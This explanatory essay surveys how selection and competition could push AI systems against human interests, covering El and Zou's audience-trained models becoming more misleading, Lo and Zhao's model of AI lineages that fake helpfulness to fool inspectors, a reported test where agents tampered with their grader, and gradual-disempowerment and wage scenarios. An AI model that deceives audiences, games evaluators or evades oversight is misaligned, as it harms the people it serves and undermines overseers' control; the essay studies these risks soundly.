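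El and Zou trained the models on the choices of a simulated audience. For example, a model wrote two pitches for each product, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 customers with different personalities, chose between them. El and Zou trained the model to imitate the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. Neither method rewarded lying, and the models had instructions to stay truthful. But the customers saw only the pitches, so they could not check claims against a product description.

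El and Zou then let the trained and untrained versions of each model compete on new products, candidates and stories. They used GPT-4o to flag harmful messages. The table shows the results for text feedback. A 50% win rate would mean that training gave no advantage.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | Messages flagged, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation: 0.9% to 1.3% |
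| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation: 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation: 5.7% to 7.2%; populism: 26.7% to 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation: 5.1% to 6.4%; populism: 23.0% to 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation: 1.7% to 4.8%; encouraging unsafe behaviour: 1.6% to 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation: 7.8% to 5.5%; encouraging unsafe behaviour: 1.0% to 1.4% |

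Nine of the ten harm rates rose. For example, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. The gains also carried over to real people in the one case El and Zou checked, where participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales text in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%.

Most of the increases are small, however. The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, means about three more false posts in every hundred. Harmful messages also weren't always more successful. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly won more often, while Llama's posts won more often and contained less disinformation. El and Zou compared the trained models only with untrained ones, whereas Pilgrim and colleagues also used random replacement as a control. A similar control, training on randomly chosen messages, would have shown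 how much of the change came from the audience's preferences.

Together, the experiments support a weaker claim than Hendrycks's, that selection for one trait can damage another that is not rewarded, such as accuracy or honesty. Neither experiment produced systems that sought power or resisted people's control.

### How people's choices could keep AI helpful

If selection favours whatever people reward, they could try to reward systems that benefit them. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, work out when this would succeed. They divide AI systems into lineages, such as all the copies of one family of models. Each copy either uses all its resources to produce more copies or gives up a share c of them to provide a service that benefits people. (Lo and Zhao call the helpful copies "aligned", but here that means benefiting people in general, which is different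 from obeying an owner.)

Helpful AI may make people richer and better able to support AI. But this alone doesn't give helpful lineages an advantage, because unhelpful ones get the same support without using resources to help people. Helpful lineages need a benefit the others don't get, which in this model is mainly rescue after a failure.

In each generation of AI, there is a chance p of a shock that hits a whole lineage at once, such as a flaw in its shared weights. People then restore a helpful copy with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they tell them apart. AI systems may also be able to restore themselves. Let a be their capacity to do this, divided by people's capacity to restore them. For s above 1/2, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run has a helpful share of

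f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a)/(2s − 1)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. The first term, p/c, is the value of helpfulness as insurance against shocks. The second is the protection a lineage gets without being helpful, either because people rescue the wrong copies or because it can repair itself. The table shows the results when p is 2% and c is 10%.

| People's accuracy (s) | AI's self-repair capacity (a) | Helpful share |
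|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 90% | 0 | 8% |
| 85% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 95% | 0.1 | 4% |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0% |

Even perfect judgment keeps only a fifth of the copies helpful, because shocks are rare and helping uses up a significant share of a copy's output. The whole lineage can become helpful if people also reward copies in normal times, with the same accuracy. This happens when (2s − 1)B is at least c, where s is the accuracy, B is the value of each reward and c is the output used by helping, both as fractions of a copy's normal output. If accuracy is 90% and helping uses 10% of output, a reward of 12.5% is enough. Customers who could reliably recognise helpful systems and paid extra for them would therefore have more influence than people who only helped after a breakdown.

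### Why people might stop choosing carefully

Telling helpful systems from unhelpful ones takes effort, and the benefits may go to everybody. Economists call something like this a public good. If careful people never make mistakes and everyone else chooses at random, then with the numbers in the table and no self-repair, at least 71% of people have to be careful before selection favours any helpfulness.

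If careless people benefit as much as careful people, they do better overall because they skip the work of checking. In the model, careful people then become rarer until AI has no reason to be helpful. If careful people receive some extra benefit, carefulness can survive, but only if enough people are careful to begin with. When too few are, there is no helpful AI to benefit from, so careful people do the work of checking and gain nothing.

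This part of Lo and Zhao's model is less convincing because it treats carefulness as something people inherit. People can learn to be careful within a few years, and a government can pay inspectors out of taxes. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that real institutions are more complex. But businesses face a similar problem on a shorter timescale, because a firm that investigates its AI suppliers has higher costs than one that relies on other firms' investigations.

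### When AI stays partly useful but people decline

Selection may preserve some helpfulness in AI systems, but too little to keep the human population from shrinking. In Lo and Zhao's model, helpful AI activity increases human population growth and unhelpful activity reduces it, and both effects become stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. Suppose the two effects are equally strong and people's natural growth could offset at most 40% of the harm from completely unhelpful AI. At least 30% of AI activity must then be helpful to prevent population decline, since 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.7 = 0. If selection favours a helpful share of 10%, AI still provides useful services, but the human population shrinks.

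If AI can't repair itself, a shrinking human population rescues fewer copies, so AI becomes rarer and people have a chance to recover. In the cases where Lo and Zhao show that people die out, AI can outgrow them without their help. People don't always lose when AI can do this, because a growing human population can rescue more copies, which increases the benefit to AI of being helpful. Whether this happens in time can depend on chance. In one set of 1,000 such simulations with the same starting point, AI became helpful enough for lasting human growth within ten human generations in 52% of cases. Early shocks helped by slowing AI's growth, which gave people time to become numerous enough for AI to benefit from helping them.

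These results show that AI's continued usefulness would be poor evidence that people were safe, but they don't show that people are likely to decline. Lo and Zhao assume from the start that unhelpful AI reduces human numbers, and they describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

Punishing unhelpful systems has its own risks. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, being helpful reduces a system's growth by 10%, while faking helpfulness reduces it by 15%. Inspectors misjudge 10% of the systems that aren't faking. If the penalty reduces growth by less than about 12%, unhelpful systems do best. Above about 56%, fakes do best, because inspectors sometimes punish helpful systems by mistake but never catch a fake. Helpful systems do best only when the penalty is between these limits. Better inspections would widen the range.

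### Is AI more like a domestic animal?

Critics of the selection argument, including the philosopher Maarten Boudry in the 2026 article *Domesticated, not feral*, think AI evolves more like dogs than wolves. People decide which dogs breed, so friendly and obedient dogs have more puppies.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that living things evolved a drive to survive because those without one died out, but that AI has no such history. Data-centre staff keep it running, and users give it its goals. Developers and customers select it for usefulness, so he expects it to become submissive rather than selfish. He cites Boudry and Friederich (2025) to support the view that nothing in this process would create a desire for power. He thinks sycophancy is the more likely problem, with chatbots flattering users and confirming their delusions.

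This is a strong objection to the claim that competition will automatically produce power-hungry AI, and recent events give it some support. For example, when OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, it acted like a breeder who chooses not to breed a dangerous dog.

But domestication can have bad results. Breeding pugs for flat faces also produced dogs that struggle to breathe, much as the market that charged for tokens produced agents that couldn't do arithmetic. Domestic animals can also harm people other than their owners, as when a guard dog bites a stranger. Similarly, El and Zou's models learned to please their audience partly by misleading it.

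### Who does the selecting?

The comparison with dogs also assumes that a person does the selecting. Heylighen himself points out that machine learning has automated much of the selection of AI, because training adjusts a model continuously rather than after customers reject it. Companies could automate the remaining choices too.

Suppose a hotel chain uses an AI system to choose which booking assistant to buy, and tells it to look for the most bookings per pound. One assistant wins the contract by falsely telling guests that only one room is left. A human buyer might have tried the assistant and noticed the lie, but the AI system compares only bookings and cost. Even if the chain's owners dislike lying, that won't affect the choice unless they check what the assistant tells guests.

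The same can happen after the purchase, when a company decides which versions of its agents to keep. In Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, a fixed rule removed agents and a language model wrote their replacements, but nobody checked whether the answers were useful. El and Zou's experiment went further by having one language model choose the winning messages and another check them for harm.

Automated reviewers could improve or worsen selection among AI systems. They can read every conversation, which no human team could do. In Lo and Zhao's model, this would make careful choices easier and more accurate, which would help keep AI useful. But a reviewer based on the same AI model as the systems it checks may miss the same problems, and those systems may learn to fool it. Lo and Zhao note that in the OpenAI test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, much of the agents' activity went into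 understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

Automation therefore doesn't end domestication by itself. The hotel chain can still tell its AI buyer to test for honesty, and can cancel the contract. But its owners would have to notice the problem and accept fewer bookings than a rival whose assistant lies. They might also copy a rival that stopped checking, as players in the race experiment tended to match an unsafe move.

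Selection for usefulness protects people only as long as an AI system's survival depends on being useful to them. That dependence would be much weaker if automated firms traded mainly with one another, because a system could then survive without being useful to people.

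## Automated firms that stop serving people

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a 2021 post by Andrew Critch, describes an economy in which automated firms trade mainly with one another. People die out in his stories, although no single person, company or AI system is to blame. He calls the main story the "production web".

The scenario begins with software that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions to its managers. Managers soon find that the software can run their staff directly and even settle some disputes. Companies that use it make decisions faster, so the others have to adopt it or fall behind.

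The most automated companies then start to prefer trading with one another, because they can agree deals without waiting for people. They operate in materials, property, construction and utilities, and together with robotic factories they can make almost anything without outside help. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all of their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

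At this stage most people are better off, because the web sells them many goods at very low prices. But its workings become harder to follow. Because banks are too slow for them, the companies pay one another in digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them content. It's also hard to take the companies to court, since antitrust cases mostly depend on showing that consumers are worse off, and prices are very low.

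By the time people agree that the companies are working against humanity's long-term interests, the factories are well defended and everybody depends on them. The companies no longer need to keep people content, so less and less of their output goes to people. The machines can do without farmland, drinking water and oxygen, so these run down until people can't survive.

### Why it may not matter who takes each step

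Critch retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, programmers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. In a much faster version, self-running trading programs win people over with free houses within a year, and soon afterwards no one can control them.

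Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. "Agent-agnostic" means the outcome doesn't depend on who does which step, and "robust" means the process recovers from disturbances. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front.

In the production web, competition keeps the process going because a company that insists on human managers loses business to rivals and is replaced. Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down one system or company may not be enough, and that changing the conditions for everybody might even be easier. He still wants individual systems to care about human survival, and sees the two approaches as complementary.

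The matching endings are weak evidence that the process is robust, since Critch wrote all of them. They show only that the story doesn't depend on a particular order of events. A reader pointed out in a comment on Critch's post that almost every version assumes that firms always make the most efficient choice. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can object to automation. Such friction might only slow the process, but the delay could give people time to stop it.

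### Would an aligned chief executive let this happen?

In comments on the post, the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy objected that the companies in the story fail for the ordinary reason that their AI systems don't do what their owners want.

Christiano accepted that a company perfectly aligned with its shareholders would also automate everything, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as possible. But competition to produce doesn't determine what the owners do with the proceeds. He asked at what point such a company would use its resources against its own shareholders. If food and oxygen were running out, he would expect an aligned system to work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories.

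Critch replied with the case of an automated chief executive. At first it meets the board regularly, and the directors correct its plans. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without consulting them. It warns that its decisions will match the directors' wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Each company's board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because of antitrust law.

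Suppose a company that reviews its chief executive's decisions loses 5 units of business to a rival that doesn't. Suppose also that without reviews, some decisions go against the shareholders' wishes, and the shareholders lose 3 units as a result.

| One company's payoff | Rival keeps reviews | Rival drops reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps reviews | 0 | −5 |
| Drops reviews | 2 | −3 |

Each board does better by dropping the reviews, whatever its rival does, so both companies end up with −3 when they could have had 0. This happens even though no AI system has disobeyed anyone. Critch calls this outcome a bargaining failure, because both boards would prefer an agreement they haven't managed to make.

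His argument has limits, even with the same numbers. If a board expected unreviewed decisions to harm its own shareholders by more than 5, it would keep the reviews even without an agreement. Directors who expected to starve would certainly put the harm above 5. The story can therefore reach its ending only if boards fail to see the harm coming or the harm falls mostly on others. Harm to others, an externality, is quite possible, for example when a thousand companies draw water from the same river.

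Christiano didn't accept that Critch's chief executive was aligned. In his view, a system that keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting from what the board really wants is a central example of misalignment. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, and warns that a tiny shortfall can become large when repeated. If each decision has a 99.99% chance of being right, the chance that 10,000 in a row are all right is 37%. But most wrong decisions aren't disastrous, and a board that notices a bad trend can still change course.

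Part of this dispute is about words. Critch said he would have called the companies in his story "imperfectly aligned", but was happy to call them misaligned. That concedes much of Kosoy's point, because it means some systems in the original story don't do what their owners want. The automated chief executive is a better case for Critch, since it follows every instruction. But when Christiano asked what happens once food runs short, Critch gave only a general answer. He said that by then companies would have become good at agreeing on simple goals, such as production, and bad at agreeing on complex ones, such as protecting human values. He didn't describe a company deciding to take food or water from its owners.

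Christiano also asked why the companies would cooperate so well with each other. An American manufacturer that gave its methods to a Chinese competitor would do worse than one that sold them. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. This is plausible but doesn't explain why their owners would get none of the gains.

Kosoy thought obedient AI could help with the bargaining, because owners could ask their systems to design other systems that cooperate. Another commenter wondered why the automated chief executives wouldn't see the danger, warn their boards and negotiate a way out. A third argued that a handful of governments could force companies to slow down, that the same governments have avoided nuclear war, and that AI advisers would tell their leaders that they too were going to die.

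Critch still saw at least a 10% chance that competition between two or more cultures would lead to human extinction this century, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single power. By 2024 he saw a 50% chance that people would gradually hand control to AI and die out as a result. These are personal judgments, and readers can't check them from the exchange.

Christiano showed that automation and fast trade aren't enough to harm a company's owners, and Critch showed how boards could give up oversight they would all like to keep. Critch also agreed with a reader who said the story depends on failures of both alignment and coordination, and would no longer be very plausible if people made good progress on either.

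### Why institutions have needed people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this kind of argument to culture and government. It argues that large institutions mostly give people what they want, for two reasons. People steer institutions deliberately, for example by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Institutions have also needed people to work, pay taxes and fight, so those that treated people too badly weakened themselves. This need is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

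If AI does the work that people do now, institutions need people less, and people find it harder to steer those institutions. Where institutions already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. Problems in one institution can spread to others. If all institutions drift away from serving people, people could lose their influence and eventually the means to feed themselves. This could happen without a sudden leap in AI's abilities or a system that seeks power.

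Workers in the United States have received about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Companies supply coffee because people have money to buy it, and people have that money mainly because they work. If AI did the work, most people would lose that income unless governments redistributed far more than they do today.

Governments depend on people too. Governments that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think this helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies into democracies within two generations. Even a dictator needs police officers and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated police and armies would remove that check.

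Ideas have also depended on people, since a belief that ruins every community that adopts it tends to disappear with those communities. If AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates, a harmful idea could outlast its human believers.

Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted its replies online, where they became training data for later models. Models from other companies can now take on a similar personality after a few lines of prompting. This did little harm. People spread Sydney because they found it entertaining, so it doesn't show that an idea can spread without a human audience.

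### How one institution's drift could affect the others

Institutions are supposed to correct one another. For example, governments regulate companies, and public opinion restrains governments. But institutions can also influence one another in harmful ways. For decades, tobacco companies spent money to sway both politicians and the public. Companies that profit from replacing their staff could similarly lobby against limits on automation, then spend the extra profits on more lobbying.

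A remedy can also move the problem somewhere else, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everybody an income. This keeps people out of poverty, but they now depend on the government's payments, and the government no longer needs their taxes. If they respond by demanding more direct democracy, government decisions will depend more on public opinion, which AI may be shaping.

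Human disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In the relative case, people may be richer than today but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the absolute case, they can't meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

How far such a process goes depends on how strongly each loss leads to the next. If every loss of influence caused another half as large, the total would level off at twice the first loss. If every loss caused another of the same size, the process would continue until people had no influence left. The paper gives reasons to expect these links but doesn't estimate their strength, so it shows how people could lose all their influence, but not that they probably would.

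### When a government lives on AI revenue

There is more evidence on how governments treat people whose taxes they don't need. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a state funded by AI revenue with one funded by oil. It builds on the "resource curse", Richard Auty's 1993 term for the idea that countries rich in natural resources tend to do worse in the long run than others. The economist Paul Krugman describes the idea as familiar but controversial.

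A government that taxes its people's work gains from building schools, roads and reliable courts, because these make people more productive. A government funded by oil needs little more than a way to extract and export it. Drago and Laine expect AI to create incentives similar to those created by oil. Parents may still want human teachers, for example, but a government that earns nothing from educated workers has less reason to pay for schools. Drago and Laine think AI could be worse than oil because it can also replace soldiers and officials, and because it won't run out, so governments would have less reason to develop other sources of income.

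People have fared much better in some resource-rich countries than in others, however. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. From 1971 to 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, found that credible threats of revolt pushed some autocrats, including Oman's, to provide for their people.

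Drago and Laine doubt this would work against a state with advanced AI, because surveillance and autonomous drones could make a revolt hopeless. Their objection seems strong for dictatorships, but it matters less where governments can lose elections, provided the elections stay fair.

Norway did better still. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each citizen, and Norwegians are among the richest and happiest people in the world. But Norway was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. The quality of a country's institutions when AI revenue arrives may therefore matter more than the revenue itself.

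Drago and Laine also cite the Democratic Republic of Congo, where nearly three-quarters of people live on less than $2.15 a day despite an estimated $24 trillion in untapped minerals. This is weaker evidence, because untapped minerals produce no revenue and the country has suffered long wars.

The comparison with oil is also limited because oil states still need people's work. Norway gets only about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and it needs nurses, engineers and soldiers. Even the countries most dependent on oil need people to run the government and guard the wells. Their record doesn't show what would happen under a government that needed almost nobody's work, and the result could be much worse. But exceptions like Norway show that a government's financial incentives don't fully determine how it treats people.

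### Could owners and voters keep control?

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thezvi makes a stronger claim. Even if developers learn to align AI with its users, thezvi expects people to hand AI more and more power until it controls the future, and thinks they would be unlikely to survive for long.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, disputes this. If people stop earning wages, income goes to the owners of capital, who are still people. These owners can let AI systems invest it without supervising them, so competition gives the owners no reason to let the systems own anything. If AI systems did earn wages, competition from new copies might keep those wages low, and governments could tax the rest. People with money would also remain the main customers for culture, and would presumably avoid ideas that harmed them.

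The notes acknowledge that only a small minority might own enough capital to keep their influence. Most people could lose theirs, while a few owners, executives and officials kept it. The notes treat this as a concentration of power rather than the disempowerment of humanity. The distinction is fair, but people without shares would lose influence either way.

Legal ownership may also protect people less than it seems to. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of England's landed aristocracy, which owned much of the country's wealth before the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs as the economy grew. But its members kept their legal rights and stayed rich for a long time, so their disempowerment was relative rather than absolute.

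One critic of the paper thinks people can safely hand over decisions to AI, because what matters is who ultimately gets to spend the profits. A defender answered with an example of two groups that each have an AI system. Group A tells its system to make the group as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Group B adds the condition that its members must stay in charge. The defender predicts that group A will win, but that its members will no longer be in control. The critic's point is close to Christiano's. The example doesn't settle it, because the defender doesn't explain why an obedient system would refuse to return control when the week ended.

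*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also predicts that good advice from AI will protect people. If developers solve alignment, leaders can ask truthful AI systems whether their policies will leave them powerless. Only a few companies and countries would have to agree on a remedy, and they deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. The notes include a guess that everyone, leaders included, losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. That guess is based on a couple of days' thought, so the figure is very rough.

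But people don't always act on warnings. The heads of several AI companies say the technology could be catastrophic, yet they have kept building it while asking for rules that bind everyone. Advice may also be too slow to keep up with automated firms. If they can simulate a meeting in seconds, a company that takes a week to consider its adviser's warning may lose the deal. Speed matters less for big decisions that boards don't have to make every week, such as whether to give up control of the company.

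*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply by one of the paper's authors, agrees that personal AI representatives would help but argues that they would not be enough. It says that most purely economic solutions ignore where people's preferences come from. For example, if an AI companion gradually persuades somebody that politics is a waste of time, a representative that follows their preferences will ignore politics too.

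A similar worry appears in the notes' attempt at the best case for the paper. In that scenario, about 20 leading AI companies are spread across several rival blocs. People who profit from handing over control adopt beliefs that justify it, and they buy AI that flatters them and plays down what they are losing. Truthful systems remain available, but fewer and fewer people choose them. The scenario is speculative, but it explains how good advice could fail even when it is available.

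The notes also suggest that, because the process would be gradual, people could deal with problems as they appeared, with help from better AI than exists today. They would have to notice the problems while they could still fix them.

### Attempts to measure a loss of influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose economic measures that include AI's share of national output, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and the amount AI spends without supervision. For culture and politics, they suggest measuring how much popular content AI creates and how complex laws have become. They don't report results for any of these measures. Researchers have also started work on a Gradual Disempowerment Index to track how much agency people lose over time.

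*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of "situational" disempowerment in people's actual use of language models. This kind of disempowerment concerns particular interactions and is not the same as deferring to an AI. The study distinguishes it from the more permanent and widespread disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, so data on individual conversations can't show whether the latter has begun. The study also describes how the first could lead to the second. If people working with AI produce work that reflects human values less well, but do it faster and better than people working alone, they could take over much of the economy and culture.

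Drago and Laine suggest a simpler test, watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. If taxes on AI companies came to dominate state revenue as oil does in Saudi Arabia (about 75%), governments would depend much less on people's work. But the test measures only governments' incentives and not the effects of those incentives. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and the Democratic Republic of Congo about a third from mining, yet their people live very differently.

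Most of the proposed measures are ambiguous. For example, if AI systems make more decisions, people may have lost control or may have found good assistants. Sienicki and Sienicki rate human agency from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence), but a low score doesn't prove permanent disempowerment, because people may still be able to recover their influence. A single score also doesn't show whose influence remains, so the influence of a few powerful owners could mask everyone else's losses.

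Testing whether people can still take decisions back from AI might therefore be more informative. For example, a company could run part of its business without its AI systems for a week, and a regulator could check whether the board can overrule those systems. Researchers could also track whether governments elected on a promise to limit automation keep that promise. If such governments regularly failed to do so, it would be stronger evidence of disempowerment than a rise in the number of decisions AI makes.

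## How people could be priced out of work, compute and energy

People could keep the power to overrule AI systems and still lose their livelihoods because of ordinary market prices. An employer that can buy the same work from a machine won't pay a person more than the machine costs. People also have to bid against the machine's owner for electricity and land.

Suppose an AI system does as much work in a year as one office worker. It uses 1 kilowatt around the clock, or 8,760 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year, which costs about $700 at $0.08 per kWh. If the hardware costs another $5,000 a year, the total is about $5,700. Employers would then pay a person no more than about $5,700 a year for the same work. These numbers are invented. The table shows what would raise or lower this wage cap.

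| Change from the example | Wage cap per year |
|---|---|
| None | $5,700 |
| Hardware costs half as much | $3,200 |
| The machine works at a person's pace all year, while a person works 2,000 hours | $1,300 |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $6,400 |
| Chips are scarce, and the hardware rents for $30,000 a year | $30,700 |

In the last row, the chips may cost no more to make than before, but the employer has to pay $30,000 a year to use them because other companies would pay that much. That price protects wages for as long as the chip shortage lasts.

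The cap limits wages only if the buyer considers the machine's work as good as the person's, after paying for any checking it needs. Wages can also fall below the cap if many people compete for the same jobs.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

A common reply is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Even someone who is worse at every task can gain by specialising in the one where their disadvantage is smallest and trading for whatever else they need.

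Suppose a machine that costs $5,700 a year can answer 40,000 customer calls or write 2,000 reports each year, while a person can answer 10,000 calls or write 100 reports. The machine is faster at both, but writing one report takes it as long as answering 20 calls, whereas it takes the person as long as answering 100. The person and the machine's owner can therefore both gain if the person answers calls and the machine writes reports.

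The person's 10,000 calls save a quarter of a machine's year, so they are worth at most $1,425. Writing 100 reports would save only a twentieth of a machine's year, or $285. Specialising in calls multiplies the person's income by five, as the theory predicts, but the person still can't pay for food, housing and energy. Barnett (2025) makes the same point in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for Epoch AI. Anybody can find a job by accepting a low enough wage, so what matters is whether the wage is enough to live on.

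The economist Pascual Restrepo explains in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) why it is also a mistake to expect AI to specialise completely and leave the remaining work to humans. When a very large country trades with a small one, the large country usually makes both goods, and its costs set both prices. In this comparison, an economy full of AI systems would be the large country and humans would be the small one.

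### When bills rise as wages fall

An income of $1,425 might be enough if everything else became just as cheap. Many things would, because machines would do the accounting, driving and design that now make up much of their price. But food and heating might not, because they require land and energy, which AI systems also need.

Suppose AI companies bid up the price of electricity by 10 cents per kWh. A household that uses 700 kWh a month then pays $840 more a year. Running the 1-kilowatt machine also costs $876 more, so the wage cap rises by about as much as the bill, and a household with one worker hardly loses. But the cap rises less if the machine is more efficient. If engineers cut its power use to 100 watts, the same price rise adds only $88 to the cap, while the household still pays $840 more.

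The same thing can happen with land. If a field earns a farmer $500 a year from wheat and a data-centre company offers $5,000 a year to rent it, the farmer will keep growing wheat only if its price rises a great deal. Barnett imagines AI systems becoming so numerous that they push up the price of land until some people can't earn enough to eat.

In the past, wages could not stay below what people needed to survive, because hunger shrank the workforce until employers had to pay more. If AI systems can replace the missing workers, that limit disappears. The lowest possible wage then depends on the cost of running an AI system, which could be much less than the cost of keeping a person alive.

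### What economic models predict

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides work into small tasks that differ in how much computing they require. AI takes over the tasks that need the least computing first, and people crowd into those that remain, which lowers wages. But automation also encourages investment in more machines, and because the economy needs all the tasks together, more output from machines makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Wages in the model therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation.

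The table applies their formulas to the values they use in their simulations. It assumes that some tasks always remain for people.

| Share of the remaining human tasks that AI takes over each year | Long-run wage growth |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year |
| 9% | 18% a year |
| 15% | 6% a year |
| More than 18% | None, after wages collapse |

In this model, workers do best when automation is fairly fast but doesn't outpace investment. But if AI becomes able to do every task, wages collapse however much people invest. If full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before it is complete, and if it takes five years, they collapse after about three. With the simulation's starting values, a worker ends up earning about 64% less than at the start, while the economy grows by 18% a year.

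Wages can also recover. In another of their scenarios, AI quickly takes over a large share of tasks but leaves a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapse at first, then start growing again around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

These scenarios depend most on whether some work always remains beyond AI. Korinek and Suh then add an input in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, that receives 10% of income. With this input, even the slowest automation eventually hurts workers. Wages peak after about ten years because scarce land or minerals limit how many machines are worth building.

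Restrepo assumes that AI can do all work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. The wage for a skill then settles at or below the value of the computing power needed to replace it. The economy grows along with computing power but wages do not, so workers' share of total income falls towards zero.

Even so, Restrepo finds that the average wage can't fall below its level before AI. A group of workers sent to a zone without AI would produce what they produced before. In an efficient market economy, sending them there can't raise total output, so they must already add at least as much to output outside the zone, and their pay must be at least as high too.

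This result differs from the 64% wage fall in Korinek and Suh's simulation because the two start from different economies. In Restrepo's, people initially do all the work without any computing power. Korinek and Suh's workers start with machines that raise their wages, and their wage then falls to what a person would produce without machines. To match today's wages, Restrepo's zone would have to keep its share of today's machines.

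The zone would also need land and energy. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails if these are scarce, because the zone would then have to bid against the AI economy for them. He expects AI to expand the supply of both, but says that even if it didn't, total income from wages, land and other scarce inputs would still rise. A farmer who owns her fields would gain much more from that rise than a tenant in a city flat.

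He also thinks AI may never take over much of today's work, such as hospitality or live performance, because the economy can grow without more of it. Fortune (2026) summed this up by saying most jobs aren't "important enough to bother replacing". But in the model, people keep such work because so many of them are available to do it that their wages are too low to justify using a machine.

Barnett puts the scarcity of land and energy at the centre of his argument. He uses a standard formula in which output depends on technology A, labour L, capital K and land W:

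Y = A LᵃKᵇWᶜ, where a + b + c = 1

In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is aALᵃ⁻¹KᵇWᶜ, where A is technology, L is labour, K is capital and W is land. Suppose a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1. If AI makes the labour force ten times larger and nothing else changes, wages fall by 60%. If capital also grows tenfold, wages fall by only 21%, and a 26% improvement in technology would cancel the loss. But technology can't improve forever. At 1% a year, productivity would multiply by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding more AI systems to the same amount of land lowers wages.

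Barnett guesses there is about a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. The 20-year figure depends on the claim that companies could multiply AI systems much faster than they can build factories and railways, not on the physical limits of technology, which may be thousands of years away. His estimate already allows for laws that protect human workers and for customers who prefer people.

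Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of the argument that even a far superior AI could gain by trading with people, because any task it does itself takes time and resources away from other tasks. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, praise Restrepo for defining AGI in economic terms and describe his predictions as applying to a world with abundant computing power.

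Pay may follow a very different pattern in the years before full automation. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an extreme case in which AI makes the American economy 32% larger by 2030. Pay in office and other cognitive jobs is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in other jobs grows faster. Rising wages for plumbers in 2030 would be weak evidence about what they would earn once machines can do plumbing.

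### What data centres have done to electricity prices

Electricity is an early example of a scarce resource for which AI companies can compete with households. Data centres used about 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projects that they will use 6.7% to 12% by 2028, according to Shipley Energy's *How data center demand is reshaping electricity costs across the US*. Data centres also store photos and stream films, and the price estimates below don't separate AI from these other uses.

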